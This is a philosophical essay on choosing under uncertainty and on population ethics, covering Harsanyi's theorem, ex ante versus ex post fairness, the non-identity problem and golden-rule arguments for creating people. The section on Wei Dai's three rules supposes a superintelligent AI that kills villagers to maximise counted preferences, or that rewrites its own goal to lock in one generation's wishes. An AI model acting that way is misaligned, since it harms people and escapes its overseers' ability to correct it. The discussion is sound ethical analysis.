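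Utilitarians also have to choose whether to judge decisions or results. If the right act is the one with the best actual outcome, Jill ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure, but this doesn't help her because she doesn't know which one it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses her case to introduce objective, subjective and prospective senses of "ought". Roughly, these depend respectively on the facts, on what the agent believes, and on what her evidence supports. Jill ought to give the cure only in the objective sense. A utilitarian who wants to guide her has to rank acts by their expected total welfare, just as a defender of the endorsement test has to use expected ratings.

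### Two people and a sealed envelope

John takes the whole risk himself. When several people share a risk, they may agree about it beforehand but disagree afterwards. Suppose the uncle can either send Ruth and Peter on separate holidays that each rates at 50, or send one of them on a trip worth 90 and the other on a trip worth 20. If he chooses the unequal trips, who gets which depends on the name in a sealed envelope. A friend chose the name by tossing a coin, and nobody else knows it.

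| | If the envelope names Ruth | If the envelope names Peter | Expected rating for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe holidays | Ruth 50, Peter 50 | Ruth 50, Peter 50 | 50 |
| Gamble | Ruth 90, Peter 20 | Ruth 20, Peter 90 | 55 |

Before anyone opens the envelope, Ruth and Peter both endorse the gamble, because its expected value for each of them is 55, compared with 50 for the safe holidays. Afterwards, one of them will be 30 worse off than with the safe holidays. The uncle knows in advance that one of them will object to the result, but not which one. What he should do depends on when he asks them and how he combines their answers.

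| How the uncle combines the answers | Before opening the envelope | After opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds their strengths | Gamble | Gamble |
| Requires unanimity | Gamble | Neither |
| Minimises the strongest complaint, measured by amount lost | Gamble | Gamble |
| Minimises the strongest complaint, giving extra weight to the worse off | Gamble | Safe |

Adding up the strengths of Ruth's and Peter's preferences gives the same answer before and after the gamble. Beforehand, each prefers the gamble by 5, for a total of 10. Afterwards, the winner favours it by 40 and the loser opposes it by 30, so the total in its favour is still 10.

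Everyone approves of the gamble beforehand, but afterwards neither option has unanimous approval. The loser objects to the gamble, and the person named in the envelope would object to missing a trip worth 90. The uncle therefore needs a default for when they disagree, and his choice of default determines the outcome. If the default is the safe holidays, the loser can veto the gamble. If he has already promised the gamble, the winner can veto a switch to the safe holidays.

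The rule about complaints comes from Scanlon, whose later theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. On the usual reading, we compare individuals' objections one at a time and choose the act whose strongest objection is weakest. The loser of the gamble could complain about losing 30, and the winner could complain about losing 40 under the safe plan, so the gamble passes unless the loser's complaint gets extra weight because he or she ends up with less. One way to add that weight is to compare the square roots of the amounts, so that each unit matters more to someone who has fewer. The loser's complaint is then √50 − √20, or about 2.6, and the winner's is √90 − √50, or about 2.4, so the safe holidays win narrowly.

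With two people whose interests are opposed, comparing complaints gives the same result as adding gains and losses on the same scale. The methods can give different results when there are more people, as when Nina's loss of 5 outweighed Ruth's gain and Peter's gain separately, but not the two combined. In a large population, the results can differ greatly. Suppose a vaccine would spare each of a million children an illness that costs 1, but would kill one of them, at a cost of 1,000. The sum strongly favours the vaccine, and so does every child's expected welfare. But after the fact, one child has a complaint of 1,000, whereas without the vaccine no child would have had a complaint of more than 1.

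A contractualist who judges complaints after the fact must therefore forbid the vaccine, and probably much ordinary traffic and building work too. If he judges them beforehand, nobody has a complaint. But then he must accept that a policy can be certain to kill someone and still give nobody a complaint, as long as nobody knows who will die. If the doctors could identify the child in advance, that child would have an overwhelming objection.

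### Harsanyi's theorem

When everyone uses the same probabilities, adding up people's expected ratings gives the same answer as adding up their ratings of each outcome and then taking the expected value. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which Karnofsky used to defend utilitarianism, turns this consistency into an argument for adding. The theorem can be stated with four assumptions, following *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019).

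1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, she can compare any two lotteries without going round in circles, small changes in the chances don't make her preferences jump, and mixing both lotteries with the same third one doesn't reverse her preference. We can then represent her as maximising expected utility.
2. The preferences of society, or of whoever decides for it, satisfy the same axioms.
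3. If everybody likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the decider. If somebody also strictly prefers it, the decider does too. This is the Pareto principle.
4. Everyone, including the decider, uses the same probabilities.

It follows that we can represent the decider as maximising the expected value of

W = a1u1 + a2u2 + … + anun

Here u1 is the first person's utility, and a1 is a fixed positive weight that doesn't depend on how well off she is.

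The envelope example shows why someone who cares about equality cannot accept all these assumptions. Suppose the uncle would rather Ruth and Peter got 50 each than one got 90 and the other 20, whoever got the 90. Under the axioms he must then prefer the safe holidays to the gamble, since he likes both of the gamble's possible results less. But Ruth and Peter both prefer the gamble, so he has violated the Pareto principle. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) describes the general dilemma, in which anyone who wants to favour equality must give up either the requirement of rationality in social decisions or the Pareto principle.

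A decider who makes consistent choices, and who always does what people endorse in advance when they are unanimous, will act as if he were adding their utilities, even if he never intended to. This is probably the best argument that asking people which acts they endorse leads back to utilitarianism.

The theorem supports utilitarianism less than this suggests, because it doesn't require the weights to be equal. An uncle who counts Ruth ten times as much as Peter can satisfy every assumption. To get equal weights, a utilitarian must also assume impartiality and, again, a common scale.

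Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't establish that the utilities measure welfare. They describe how a person ranks lotteries, and a cautious person may rank lotteries by something other than expected welfare. Suppose Ruth and Peter's ratings do measure their welfare, but they both choose between gambles by the expected square root of it. They would reject the uncle's gamble, and the theorem would add up the square roots of their welfare. That sum would favour 50 each over 90 and 20, even though the total welfare is lower. Harsanyi assumed that his sum was utilitarian. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in an earlier draft of their paper, report that Sen denied this and that the debate is unsettled. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that choices between gambles are the best evidence we have of how much more someone values one thing than another, but he needs an argument that caution doesn't distort that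 evidence.

*Probability in Ethics* recommends using the theorem to organise evaluative questions. When it is used this way, anyone who rejects adding has to say which assumption they are giving up.

### Deciding as one would with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, reject the ex ante version of the Pareto principle, according to which we should choose an alternative if it has higher expected utility for every person. In their main example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine would leave both boys with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The other would leave one boy fully sighted and the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with each boy equally likely to be the one with full sight.

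Each boy's expected utility is 0.825 with the risky medicine and 0.8 with the safe one, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours the risky one. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa rightly cares about the worse off. If she knew which boy the risky medicine would leave severely impaired, she would choose the safe one, which gives both boys 0.8. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should therefore choose the safe medicine even though she doesn't know.

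They ask us to imagine that each boy has a guardian concerned only with his interests. Guardians who knew as little as Teresa would both choose the risky medicine. But their agreement reflects only what seems good for the boys. If Teresa knew that Bill would do badly, she couldn't justify the risky medicine to him by pointing out that his guardian had approved it without knowing this. If she could easily find out who would do badly, she ought to.

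Teresa cannot consult fully informed guardians, but she can infer that one would support the risky medicine and the other would oppose it. She would side with the boy who stood to lose, whichever he was, so she already knows what she would choose with full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that rationality requires her to make that choice now. Fleurbaey similarly argues that if you can infer what an all-knowing adviser who shares your values would recommend, you should do it.

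He also gives an example of what can happen if we look only at expectations. Suppose climate change will either benefit people at extreme latitudes and harm those at low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being will be much worse than it would have been without climate change. But if nobody knows which will happen, everyone's expected utility may be as high as before. Someone who cares about equality only in expectations would then have to call the change harmless, even though they are certain they will later consider it a disaster.

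With full information, Jill would choose B in one case and C in the other. She can't yet identify which she would choose, so the principle doesn't tell her to gamble with John's life, despite the article's title. The principle also leaves Teresa free to go by expected utility if Adam is her only patient, since the better medicine for him depends on how things turn out. It gives different advice to a utilitarian, who should choose the risky medicine because he would prefer a total of 1.65 to 1.6 if he knew everything. The argument therefore depends on already accepting that equality, or extra concern for the worse off, can justify a lower total.

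Their real example is a 2009 decision by the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force on routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harms of testing and follow-up slightly outweighed the expected benefits, and recommended against routine screening. But screening would have considerably helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine moving money from services that give every woman a modest benefit into equipment or training that reduces false alarms, so that screening is no longer a burden on balance. Each woman's overall expectations might still be slightly lower than under the existing policy, but many fewer women would die early, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think officials would have reason to make the change. They don't conclude that doctors should have urged women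 to accept a test that was bad for them on balance.

One objection is that this overrides people's own decisions. If Adam and Bill were rational adults who both wanted the risky medicine, Teresa would apparently be treating them as children. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that autonomy may not require deference to badly informed preferences, and that it covers only choices a person has a right to make. Teresa rightfully controls the medicines, so the choice is hers. The appeal to her control is convincing for a stranger giving something away, but it wouldn't justify a doctor injecting a patient who had refused. The reply about poor information is weaker. Nobody knows in advance how a treatment will turn out, and if that were enough to remove a patient's authority, no patient could authorise surgery.

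Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve concede that the case changes if Adam and Bill have appointed Teresa to pursue their expected interests. She may then have good reason to do what they both want. Doctors are often in this position. Public officials are partly in it, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say officials must also distribute health fairly.

Another objection is that the risky medicine at least gives the boys an equal chance. The economist Peter Diamond argued that tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets a prize can be better than simply giving it to one of them, even though only one gets it either way. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't decide whether he is right. If he is, a full description of the outcome has to include the severely impaired boy's fair chance of full sight, which is a feature of the act, like the uncle's broken promise. Teresa must then ask whether 0.8 for each boy is better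 than 1 for one and 0.65 for the other after a fair draw, and she may decide that it isn't. She can still choose as she would with full information, but the principle no longer determines which medicine that is.

A concern for the worse off can also make a decider too cautious. Suppose the uncle's envelope contained a single word that gave both siblings trips worth 90 or both trips worth 20, with equal chances. No inequality could result, and each would still expect 55. But an uncle who added up expected square roots would keep them both at 50, against their wishes. Fleurbaey avoids this by first asking what equal level for everyone would be as good as each possible result, and then taking the expected value of those levels. When the decider uses square roots, the equal level for two people is

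e = ((√u1 + √u2) / 2)²

If one sibling gets a trip worth 90 and the other gets one worth 20, e is about 48.7, so the uncle prefers 50 each. If both get 90 or both get 20, e is 90 or 20, with an expected value of 55, so he takes the gamble they want.

The drawback is that he can no longer ignore people whom his choice doesn't affect. How much he should do for Ruth and Peter may depend on how well off everyone else is, including people who died long ago. Adding up utilities avoids this, because anyone whose utility stays the same drops out of the comparison.

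### Agreement for opposite reasons

Ruth and Peter agree about the chances, but when people disagree about the facts, they may all endorse an act that is certain to do more harm than good. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same act for conflicting reasons. In his example, a poor country with old traditions could build a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. One group wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and people to end a way of life it considers backward. The other wants it because it expects a little more convenience and no threat to a way of life it loves.

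A later version by Mongin and Pivato is about a bridge between an island and the mainland. The Islanders expect and want most of the traffic to leave the island, while the Mainlanders expect and want the opposite. The following numbers fit the story.

| | Most traffic leaves the island | Most traffic comes to the island | Believed chance that most traffic leaves | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
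| Islanders | +10 | −20 | 80% | +4 |
| Mainlanders | −20 | +10 | 20% | +4 |

Both groups endorse the bridge. But whichever way the traffic goes, one group will gain 10 and the other will lose 20, so the total will fall by 10. A utilitarian can see this without knowing which group is right about the traffic. So could anyone who asked the groups to rate the outcomes rather than vote on the bridge.

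This is why Harsanyi's theorem needs shared probabilities. Mongin had earlier proved that when people differ in both beliefs and values, a decision-maker generally cannot satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice and follow every unanimous preference. Depending on the form of the Pareto principle, either the two requirements contradict each other or the decision-maker must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities.

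Mongin's direct argument against following spurious unanimity doesn't depend on that theorem, and it doesn't assume that anyone is irrational. Mongin holds that someone deciding for society needs reasons, and that people's preferences between social options aren't reasons by themselves. The decider therefore has to look at why people have their preferences. If their reasons conflict, and the decider has no further principle for choosing between them, their agreement gives him no reason either to build the bridge or not to build it.

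This kind of agreement is easy to produce. Mongin and Pivato discuss an example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler in which two people agree to a duel because each expects to win. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* describes two sides agreeing to go to war because both are confident.

One might object that people are entitled to make their own mistakes. If the Islanders and the Mainlanders vote for the bridge and pay for it themselves, it seems high-handed to stop them. Mongin's distinction between the Pareto principle and democratic sovereignty answers this objection. Democratic sovereignty holds that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. If people vote tactically, they can unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them ranked last, and that candidate is still legitimately elected. A defender of the endorsement test can therefore treat the vote for the bridge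 as permission to build it, but not also as evidence that the bridge will be good for the voters.

Mongin finds that he can avoid his impossibility result by counting unanimity only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values. Even then, unanimity can be misleading evidence, because each person may know something that the others don't.

Mongin and Pivato illustrate this with a card drawn from a pack containing a single joker. Alice and Bob must jointly bet either that the card is the joker or that it isn't, and will share the winnings. Alice privately learns that the card isn't black, and Bob privately learns that it isn't red. Each now thinks there is about a 4% chance that it is the joker, so both want to bet against it. But a card that is neither black nor red must be the joker. Averaging Alice's and Bob's probabilities would still give about 4%. Mongin and Pivato call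 this situation complementary ignorance.

Alice and Bob need to talk to each other. Asking them to rate outcomes wouldn't help, since they already want the same thing. In a similar example from Mongin, two people each privately draw a ball from an urn, and both change their estimates once they hear what the other thinks. Someone collecting endorsements should therefore let people exchange information before counting their answers, and should also ask for their reasons, because a show of hands would look the same for the bridge, the card bet and the uncle's envelope.

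### Whose prospects they are

Even when everybody agrees about the facts, it may be unclear what a person can expect from an act. Anna Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that someone's prospects depend on how we describe her. The philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, but a person who doesn't know this can believe things about Hesperus that she doesn't believe about Phosphorus. Similarly, a person who doesn't know that two names refer to the same patient can believe things about the patient under one name that she doesn't believe under the other.

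In Mahtani's example, Penelope is a doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. Reception tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will come later. Penelope knows that these are Alice and Belinda, but not which is which. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. She can give Ms Smith the full dose or give each patient half.

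| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first to arrive | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Penelope thinks of her patients as Alice and Belinda, treating the first to arrive is better for both. If she thinks of the same two patients as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, it is much worse for Ms Jones. Penelope's information is the same in both halves of the table, so the ex ante Pareto principle gives no definite answer until someone specifies which descriptions count.

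Mahtani considers two ways of completing it. One is to call an act better for everyone if it gives everyone better prospects under at least one set of descriptions. She shows that this makes the principle almost equivalent to utilitarianism. Suppose six people would get 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Using the hidden result of a die roll, we can invent six descriptions, such as "the person who is A if the die shows one, B if it shows two, and so on", each equally likely to fit any of the six people. Under these descriptions, everyone's prospects equal the average, 2, so the act with the higher total gives everyone better prospects.

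Mahtani prefers a stricter principle that requires better prospects under every set of descriptions. The uncle's gamble fails it because the gamble offers Ruth and Peter 55 each but "the person not named in the envelope" only 20. By the same reasoning, the principle doesn't require Teresa to choose the risky medicine, so she can protect the worse-off boy without violating it. The version of the gamble that gives both siblings 90 or both 20 still passes, because changing the descriptions makes no difference when both get the same.

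One objection is that some of these descriptions are contrived. It is less natural to care about the prospects of "Chris if the coin landed heads, otherwise Dom" than about Alice's. Mahtani replies that this phrase still picks out a real person. A bystander who had seen the coin could show the decider photographs of that person and talk about him until he seemed more familiar than Chris or Dom. Mahtani sees no principled way to exclude such descriptions.

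Her stricter principle has a drawback, though. Suppose Martha can have 4 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 0, while Neil gets 15 whatever happens. The risk gives Martha an expected 4.5 and leaves Neil unaffected, so it looks better. But we can invent a description that fits Martha when she would lose and Neil when she would win. The risk lowers the prospects of whoever fits that description from 9.5 to 7.5, so the principle no longer recommends it. This is hard to accept if Martha wants to take the risk and Neil doesn't mind.

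The endorsement test has a partial answer to Mahtani, because the people whose endorsement matters think of themselves as "I". When Martha endorses the risk, she needs no other description to know whose prospects she is considering. But people's approval can change with what they know about themselves. If Penelope telephones her two patients before they set out, neither knows who will arrive first, and both should approve of treating the first to arrive. If she asks them when one is already in the foyer and the other is stuck in traffic, the late one will object.

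Penelope also can't rely on "I" if her patients are unconscious. She then has to estimate what each would endorse and decide whether she is thinking about Alice, whose medical history she knows, or about the woman who arrived second.

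## People who exist only if the act is done

Both of Penelope's patients exist whichever one she treats, but some acts determine who will ever exist. Suppose Nina is now thirty and could have a daughter, Clara, but doesn't want children. Clara is what the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) calls a merely possible person, someone whose future existence depends on what we do now.

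The table shows how Nina and Clara would rate their own lives if Clara were healthy and if she had a painful illness. A rating of 0 means that the person considers her life no better and no worse than never having existed.

| | Nina | Clara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child | 70 | does not exist | 70 |
| Healthy Clara | 65 | 60 | 125 |
| Clara with the illness | 65 | −40 | 25 |

If Nina has a healthy daughter, Clara, then Clara can approve by 60, which outweighs Nina's loss of 5. If Nina stays childless, she is the only person to ask, and she approves. Both choices therefore pass in hindsight, as the college and the bank did for Ruth. But Ruth's uncle could ask her beforehand, whereas Clara can't approve or complain unless Nina has already had her.

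### Comparing the worlds directly

A total utilitarian compares the totals, 125 and 70, and concludes that Nina ought to have the healthy child. This conclusion doesn't depend on Clara's approval. On this view, adding a person whose welfare is above zero makes the world better unless other people lose at least as much.

The standard objection to total utilitarianism is that it ranks a large enough population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people with excellent lives, each rated 80, have a total wellbeing of 800 billion, while a trillion people with lives barely worth living, each rated 1, have a total of 1,000 billion.

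Utilitarians can avoid the repugnant conclusion by maximising average welfare, but then they must accept that adding people at −80 improves a world in which everyone else is at −90. Critical-level utilitarianism, discussed in *Critical-level utilitarianism and the population-ethics dilemma*, instead counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive level. If that level is 10, each of a trillion people at 1 counts for −9, so the smaller population is better. But a critical-level utilitarian would then have to prefer creating ten people at −30, who wish they had never existed, to creating a hundred people at 5, who are glad to be alive, because the first makes the world worse by 400 and the second by 500.

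*Puzzles for everyone* calls population ethics "pick your poison" and criticises the philosopher Kieran Setiya for swiftly dismissing the total view. Since every view has unwelcome implications, pointing to one isn't enough to refute a view. This is a fair point about method, but it doesn't make the trillion dreary lives more attractive.

Total utilitarians also need a zero point, and a person's own judgement can supply it. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, set zero at the quality of life where the person living it, if her preferences were idealised, would be indifferent between that life and never existing. A utilitarian who adopts this definition does in a sense consult Clara, but only about how good her life is, and he decides for himself whether Nina should create her.

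### Wei Dai's three rules

A preference utilitarian has to decide whose preferences to count. In *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai considers three answers, imagining for each a super-intelligent AI that maximises the satisfaction of the preferences it counts.

| Rule | Whose preferences the AI adds up when it rates a history of the world |
|---|---|
| U | Everyone who ever exists in that history |
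| U′ | Everyone alive when the AI makes its decision |
| U″ | Everyone alive at one fixed date |

Suppose the AI looks after a village of ten people, each of whom rates the present course of events at 50, so U is 500. It could kill them and use their land to support a hundred new people with very simple tastes. The villagers would rate this history at −20 each and the newcomers would rate it at 50 each, so U would rise to 4,800. The villagers' objections count because they existed in that history, but the newcomers' ratings outweigh them. Oesterheld's formula has the same weakness, since it adds up the goals of whatever structures occur in the history it rates. An AI using U could also change the villagers' tastes, as Zinke's machine would.

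Under U′ the newcomers don't count, so the villagers are safe. But the AI's goal changes as people are born and die. Suppose today's villagers want to preserve a forest for ever, and the AI predicts that their grandchildren will want to clear it for farmland. If the AI keeps U′, it will protect the forest now and cut it down later. That is a bad result by its present goal, so Wei Dai argues that it would rewrite itself to maximise U″, which permanently counts only today's villagers.

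A commenter objects that only a badly programmed AI would do this, because a goal that changes over time differs from one frozen at its present value. A designer could indeed tell the AI to serve whoever is alive at each moment and never to restrict its own later choices. But the AI would then spend decades guarding a forest it expected to cut down later, and today's villagers would have good reason to ask for something more reliable.

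U″ is stable, but it gives one generation control of the future. Even if the grandchildren unanimously wanted farmland, the AI would refuse them. Wei Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want the preferences of whoever is alive at an arbitrary date to shape the whole future. Another commenter replies that many people alive now care about later generations, and that an AI serving them would take this into account. That would help the grandchildren if their grandparents were generous, but the AI would still give no weight to the grandchildren's own wishes.

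Anyone using the endorsement test must also choose whom to ask, and has the same three options. They can ask everyone who will exist if the act is done, which favours acts that create enthusiastic supporters. They can ask whoever is alive at each moment, and reverse their decisions as the population changes. Or they can ask one generation and ignore everyone born later. Giving people already alive a veto would stop the AI from killing the villagers, but it wouldn't settle what should happen to the forest.

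Wei Dai mentions a broader approach from the economist Robin Hanson, who tries to account for past people, future people and people who could exist but never will. Wei Dai didn't think Hanson had worked out the details. One commenter points out that if the AI gave every logically possible set of preferences equal weight, they would cancel out, because each set has an exact opposite. So somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice largely determines the answer.

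### Doing to others what we are glad of

The golden rule seems to offer a way to take Clara into account without adding up the value of whole worlds. Hare (1975), in *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, extends the rule in two steps. He first applies it to the past, because what we wish people had done to us should matter as much as what we wish them to do in future. He then replaces what we wish in imagined cases with what we are glad actually happened, so the rule becomes that we should do to others "what we are glad was done to us".

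Most of us are glad that nobody ended the pregnancy that produced us. Hare concludes that, other things being equal, we shouldn't end a pregnancy that would produce someone whose life would have whatever makes us glad to be alive. People who aren't glad they were born still have to follow this rule, because if they had been going to be glad, they would want nobody to have ended the pregnancy that produced them.

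The argument doesn't depend on the embryo already being a person. The philosopher Michael Tooley imagined a drug that would give an embryo kitten a human mind, and denied that anyone would be obliged not to abort it. Hare asks us to suppose that he had developed from such a kitten. He would presumably be as glad as anyone else that it had survived.

Hare doesn't conclude that abortion is always wrong. If a couple expects a severely disabled child and would have a healthy child later only if they ended the pregnancy, Hare weighs the interests of both possible children. The healthy child, whom he calls Andrew, would also be glad to exist. But then whether Andrew has been conceived yet can't matter much, so the argument also applies to contraception and to Nina's wish to stay childless. By that argument, Nina ought to have Clara unless her reasons for staying childless outweigh Clara's sixty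 points.

Paul Christiano, whom Carlsmith cites on the golden rule, also connects it with creating people. In *The Golden Rule*, a 2014 post on his blog *Rational Altruist*, he wrote that the rule captures most of his moral intuitions, and asked how such a popular principle had led him to relatively unusual views. According to a computer-generated abstract of the post, those views give unusual weight to future generations and to bringing people into existence, because he treats other people's preferences about coming into existence as he would treat his own. The abstract also says that he recognises possible problems with the preferences of people who don't exist.

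Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, imagines a man named Wilbur who can use a machine to look through Carlsmith's whole life before deciding whether to create him. Wilbur could spend a pleasant afternoon walking to a café, but instead he spends several tedious hours filling in forms and adjusting instruments so that Carlsmith can live. Carlsmith would thank Wilbur as he would thank someone who had saved his life, and would willingly pay him. He then imagines that he has the machine himself and can create Michael, who would love his life just as much. Since Carlsmith would want others to give him the chance to live, he thinks he has a reason to give Michael that chance.

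One objection is that existing can't be *better* for Michael than not existing, because he doesn't exist in the other world and so can't be worse off there. Carlsmith isn't very troubled by this. He suggests that life could be good for Michael without being better for him than something else, or that we could say existing is better for him even though he exists in only one of the two worlds. Carlsmith doesn't claim that he owes it to Michael to create him, or that he would wrong Michael by going for a walk instead.

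Harman's point about the deaf man's attachment to his life presents a harder problem, since Michael's gladness would also exist only because Carlsmith had created him. Carlsmith can reply that Michael would be glad because his life contained friendship, love and work he was proud of, which would be good even if he took them for granted. This reply is reasonable, but it makes Michael's gladness evidence that his life is good. The reason to create him would then be the goodness of his life, which is also what a total utilitarian cares about.

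Hare's move from what people wish for to what they are glad of also matters more than he allows. Someone who exists can wish for things she will never get, but only people who exist can be glad that they do. So if we ask what people are glad of, we cannot get a different answer from anyone we failed to create.

### Claims that depend on existing

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, denies that utilitarians must favour creating happy people. He takes the classical view to be that everyone should be as happy as possible, which means that *if* a person exists, he should be as happy as possible. Nina doesn't violate this principle by having no children. In a slogan that Carlsmith quotes, Narveson favours "making people happy" but is "neutral about making happy people".

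Most people think that Nina has a strong reason not to have Clara if Clara would have the painful illness, but no comparable duty to have her if she would be healthy. Philosophers call this combination the procreation asymmetry. A natural defense is that we must take account of a person's interests only if she exists at some time, a principle that *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* examines. If Nina has the ill child, a real person will suffer and can complain, whereas not having the healthy child deprives nobody.

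However, the principle doesn't produce the asymmetry by itself. If Nina has the healthy child, Clara will exist, and her interests will then count in favour of what Nina did. To get the asymmetry, we must also decide that an act can be wrong because someone would object to it, but can't be required because someone would approve of it. Leaving Nina's own wishes aside, the results depend on which answers we count.

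| Answers counted from those who exist after the act | Ill Clara | Healthy Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Objections only | Nina must not have her | Nina may have her or not |
| Approval only | No reason against having her | Nina has a reason to have her |
| Both | Nina must not have her | Nina has a reason to have her |

A defender of the top row can appeal to stability. If Nina has the ill child, she immediately has a reason to wish she hadn't, and she could have predicted this. If she doesn't have the healthy child, she will never meet anyone whose interests give her a reason to change her mind. But a lack of later objections doesn't make an act good. Nobody objects to Zinke's machine after going through it, and nobody would be left to object to an act that left no people in the world.

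Counting only objections also makes risk hard to justify. Suppose Nina's child has a 99% chance of being healthy, with a wellbeing of 60, and a 1% chance of having the illness, with a wellbeing of −40. The expected objection is 1% of 40, or 0.4. If the healthy outcome counts for nothing, Nina should have a child only if she or other people would gain more than 0.4 from it. Almost every pregnancy carries some risk of a terrible life, so across a large population this comes close to a case against having children at all.

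We could say that the child's expected happiness offsets the risk but creates no duty to have her. The sum would then be 59.4 − 0.4 = 59, and Nina could choose whether to have the child. This seems closer to what most people believe. But it requires a rule for how much happiness in the likely outcome makes up for misery in the unlikely one. The obvious rule is to multiply each by its probability and add, as a utilitarian would.

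Broome objects that neutrality is inconsistent. If Nina's having no child is as good as her having a child with a welfare level of 60, and also as good as her having one with a welfare level of 90, then the two children's lives must be equally good, which they aren't. A defender of neutrality can answer that having a child and having none are incomparable, not equal. Similarly, someone may think a career in law is neither better nor worse than one in music, and still think so after the law firm offers slightly more money. This answer avoids the contradiction but gives up a complete ranking of worlds.

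### Two possible children

Suppose Nina changes her mind and wants a child. She has an infection that will clear up in three months. If she conceives now, she will have Clara, whose health will be poor but who will rate her life at 40. If she waits, she will have a different child, David, who will rate his at 80. Most people think Nina should wait. But if she doesn't, Clara has no complaint, because she would never have existed if Nina had waited. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem.

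A total utilitarian has a simple answer, since 80 is more than 40. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) argues that the case is a serious problem for every theory on which, other things being equal, we are permitted but not required to create happy people. On "narrow" theories of this kind, what matters is how an act affects each particular person, so there is nothing wrong with conceiving Clara. The paper argues that in an expanded version of the case, these theories imply at least one of three implausible verdicts.

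"Wide" theories treat Clara and David as if they were two possible futures for one person, Nina's child. Conceiving now gives that child 40 when it could have had 80, which counts as a loss of 40. Such theories can therefore imply that Nina should wait without implying that she must have a child. But no actual person suffers the loss. If Nina conceives now, Clara is glad that Nina didn't wait, and if Nina has no objection either, these theories imply that the act was wrong even though everyone it affected endorses it.

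In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses another of Parfit's thought experiments, in which one person divides into two people who each continue her life. Such cases make it hard to distinguish benefiting someone who exists from creating someone new. Suppose Nina could divide into a thousand women whose lives were all barely worth living. If each woman's life counts as a benefit to Nina, the total could favour dividing over Nina's one excellent life, which looks like the Repugnant Conclusion again. Thornley argues that person-affecting views either face such problems or do not depend very much on whom an act affects.

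### Clippy's preferences about a world without her

The golden-rule argument assumes that a possible person would want us to create her. Carlsmith's paperclip-loving AI, Clippy, shows that she might not, because Clippy values her own existence only as a way of getting more paperclips.

Suppose an engineer has enough metal and electricity to make 1,000 paperclips. If she uses most of them to build Clippy, who wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, Clippy will make only 600 in her lifetime. Someone who wants to satisfy Clippy's preferences should make the 1,000 paperclips and never build her. If the engineer builds Clippy anyway, Clippy will be annoyed to learn that the metal could have made more paperclips.

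Clara can feel pleasure only in a world where she exists, but making paperclips satisfies Clippy's preference even in a world where Clippy doesn't exist. Preference utilitarians who want to count possible people must therefore decide whether to count their preferences in worlds where these people never exist.

If those preferences count, there are infinitely many possible agents to satisfy. Some want paperclips, some want no paperclips, and many don't mind whether they exist as long as they get what they want. Carlsmith finds trying to arrange the universe to suit all of them both hopeless and unappealing. This is Hanson's approach, but without specifying how much weight each agent's preferences get.

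If preferences count only in worlds where the agent exists, the engineer scores 600 for building Clippy and nothing for making paperclips herself. She would then build Clippy for its sake even though Clippy would prefer that she didn't. The rule also gives her a reason to create agents whose wishes can't be frustrated. Carlsmith imagines filling the universe with tiny unconscious agents who want two plus two to equal four.

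The endorsement test does better here, because under it Clippy judges the act against its alternatives. She objects to being built if the engineer would otherwise make 1,000 paperclips, and approves if the engineer would otherwise make none. But her approval in the second case doesn't show that the engineer has any duty to build her, just as Clara's approval didn't establish a duty.

### Counting only frustration

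A preference utilitarian can avoid rewarding the creation of easily satisfied agents by giving satisfied preferences no positive value. Frustrated preferences still count against a world, so the best possible score is zero. On this view, which some philosophers call antifrustrationism, creating a preference and then satisfying it adds no value, so creating trillions of agents who are pleased about arithmetic would not make the world better.

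The ill Clara would have many frustrated wishes, including the wish to be free of pain. If Nina doesn't have the healthy Clara, she frustrates none of Clara's wishes, because Clara has none. This explains the asymmetry more directly than counting objections does.

But even a healthy Clara would have some frustrated wishes. Carlsmith points out that, on this view, an empty world would be better than a utopia in which one person gets a paper cut, because the empty world scores zero and the utopia scores slightly less. Everyone in the utopia, including the person with the paper cut, might think this absurd.

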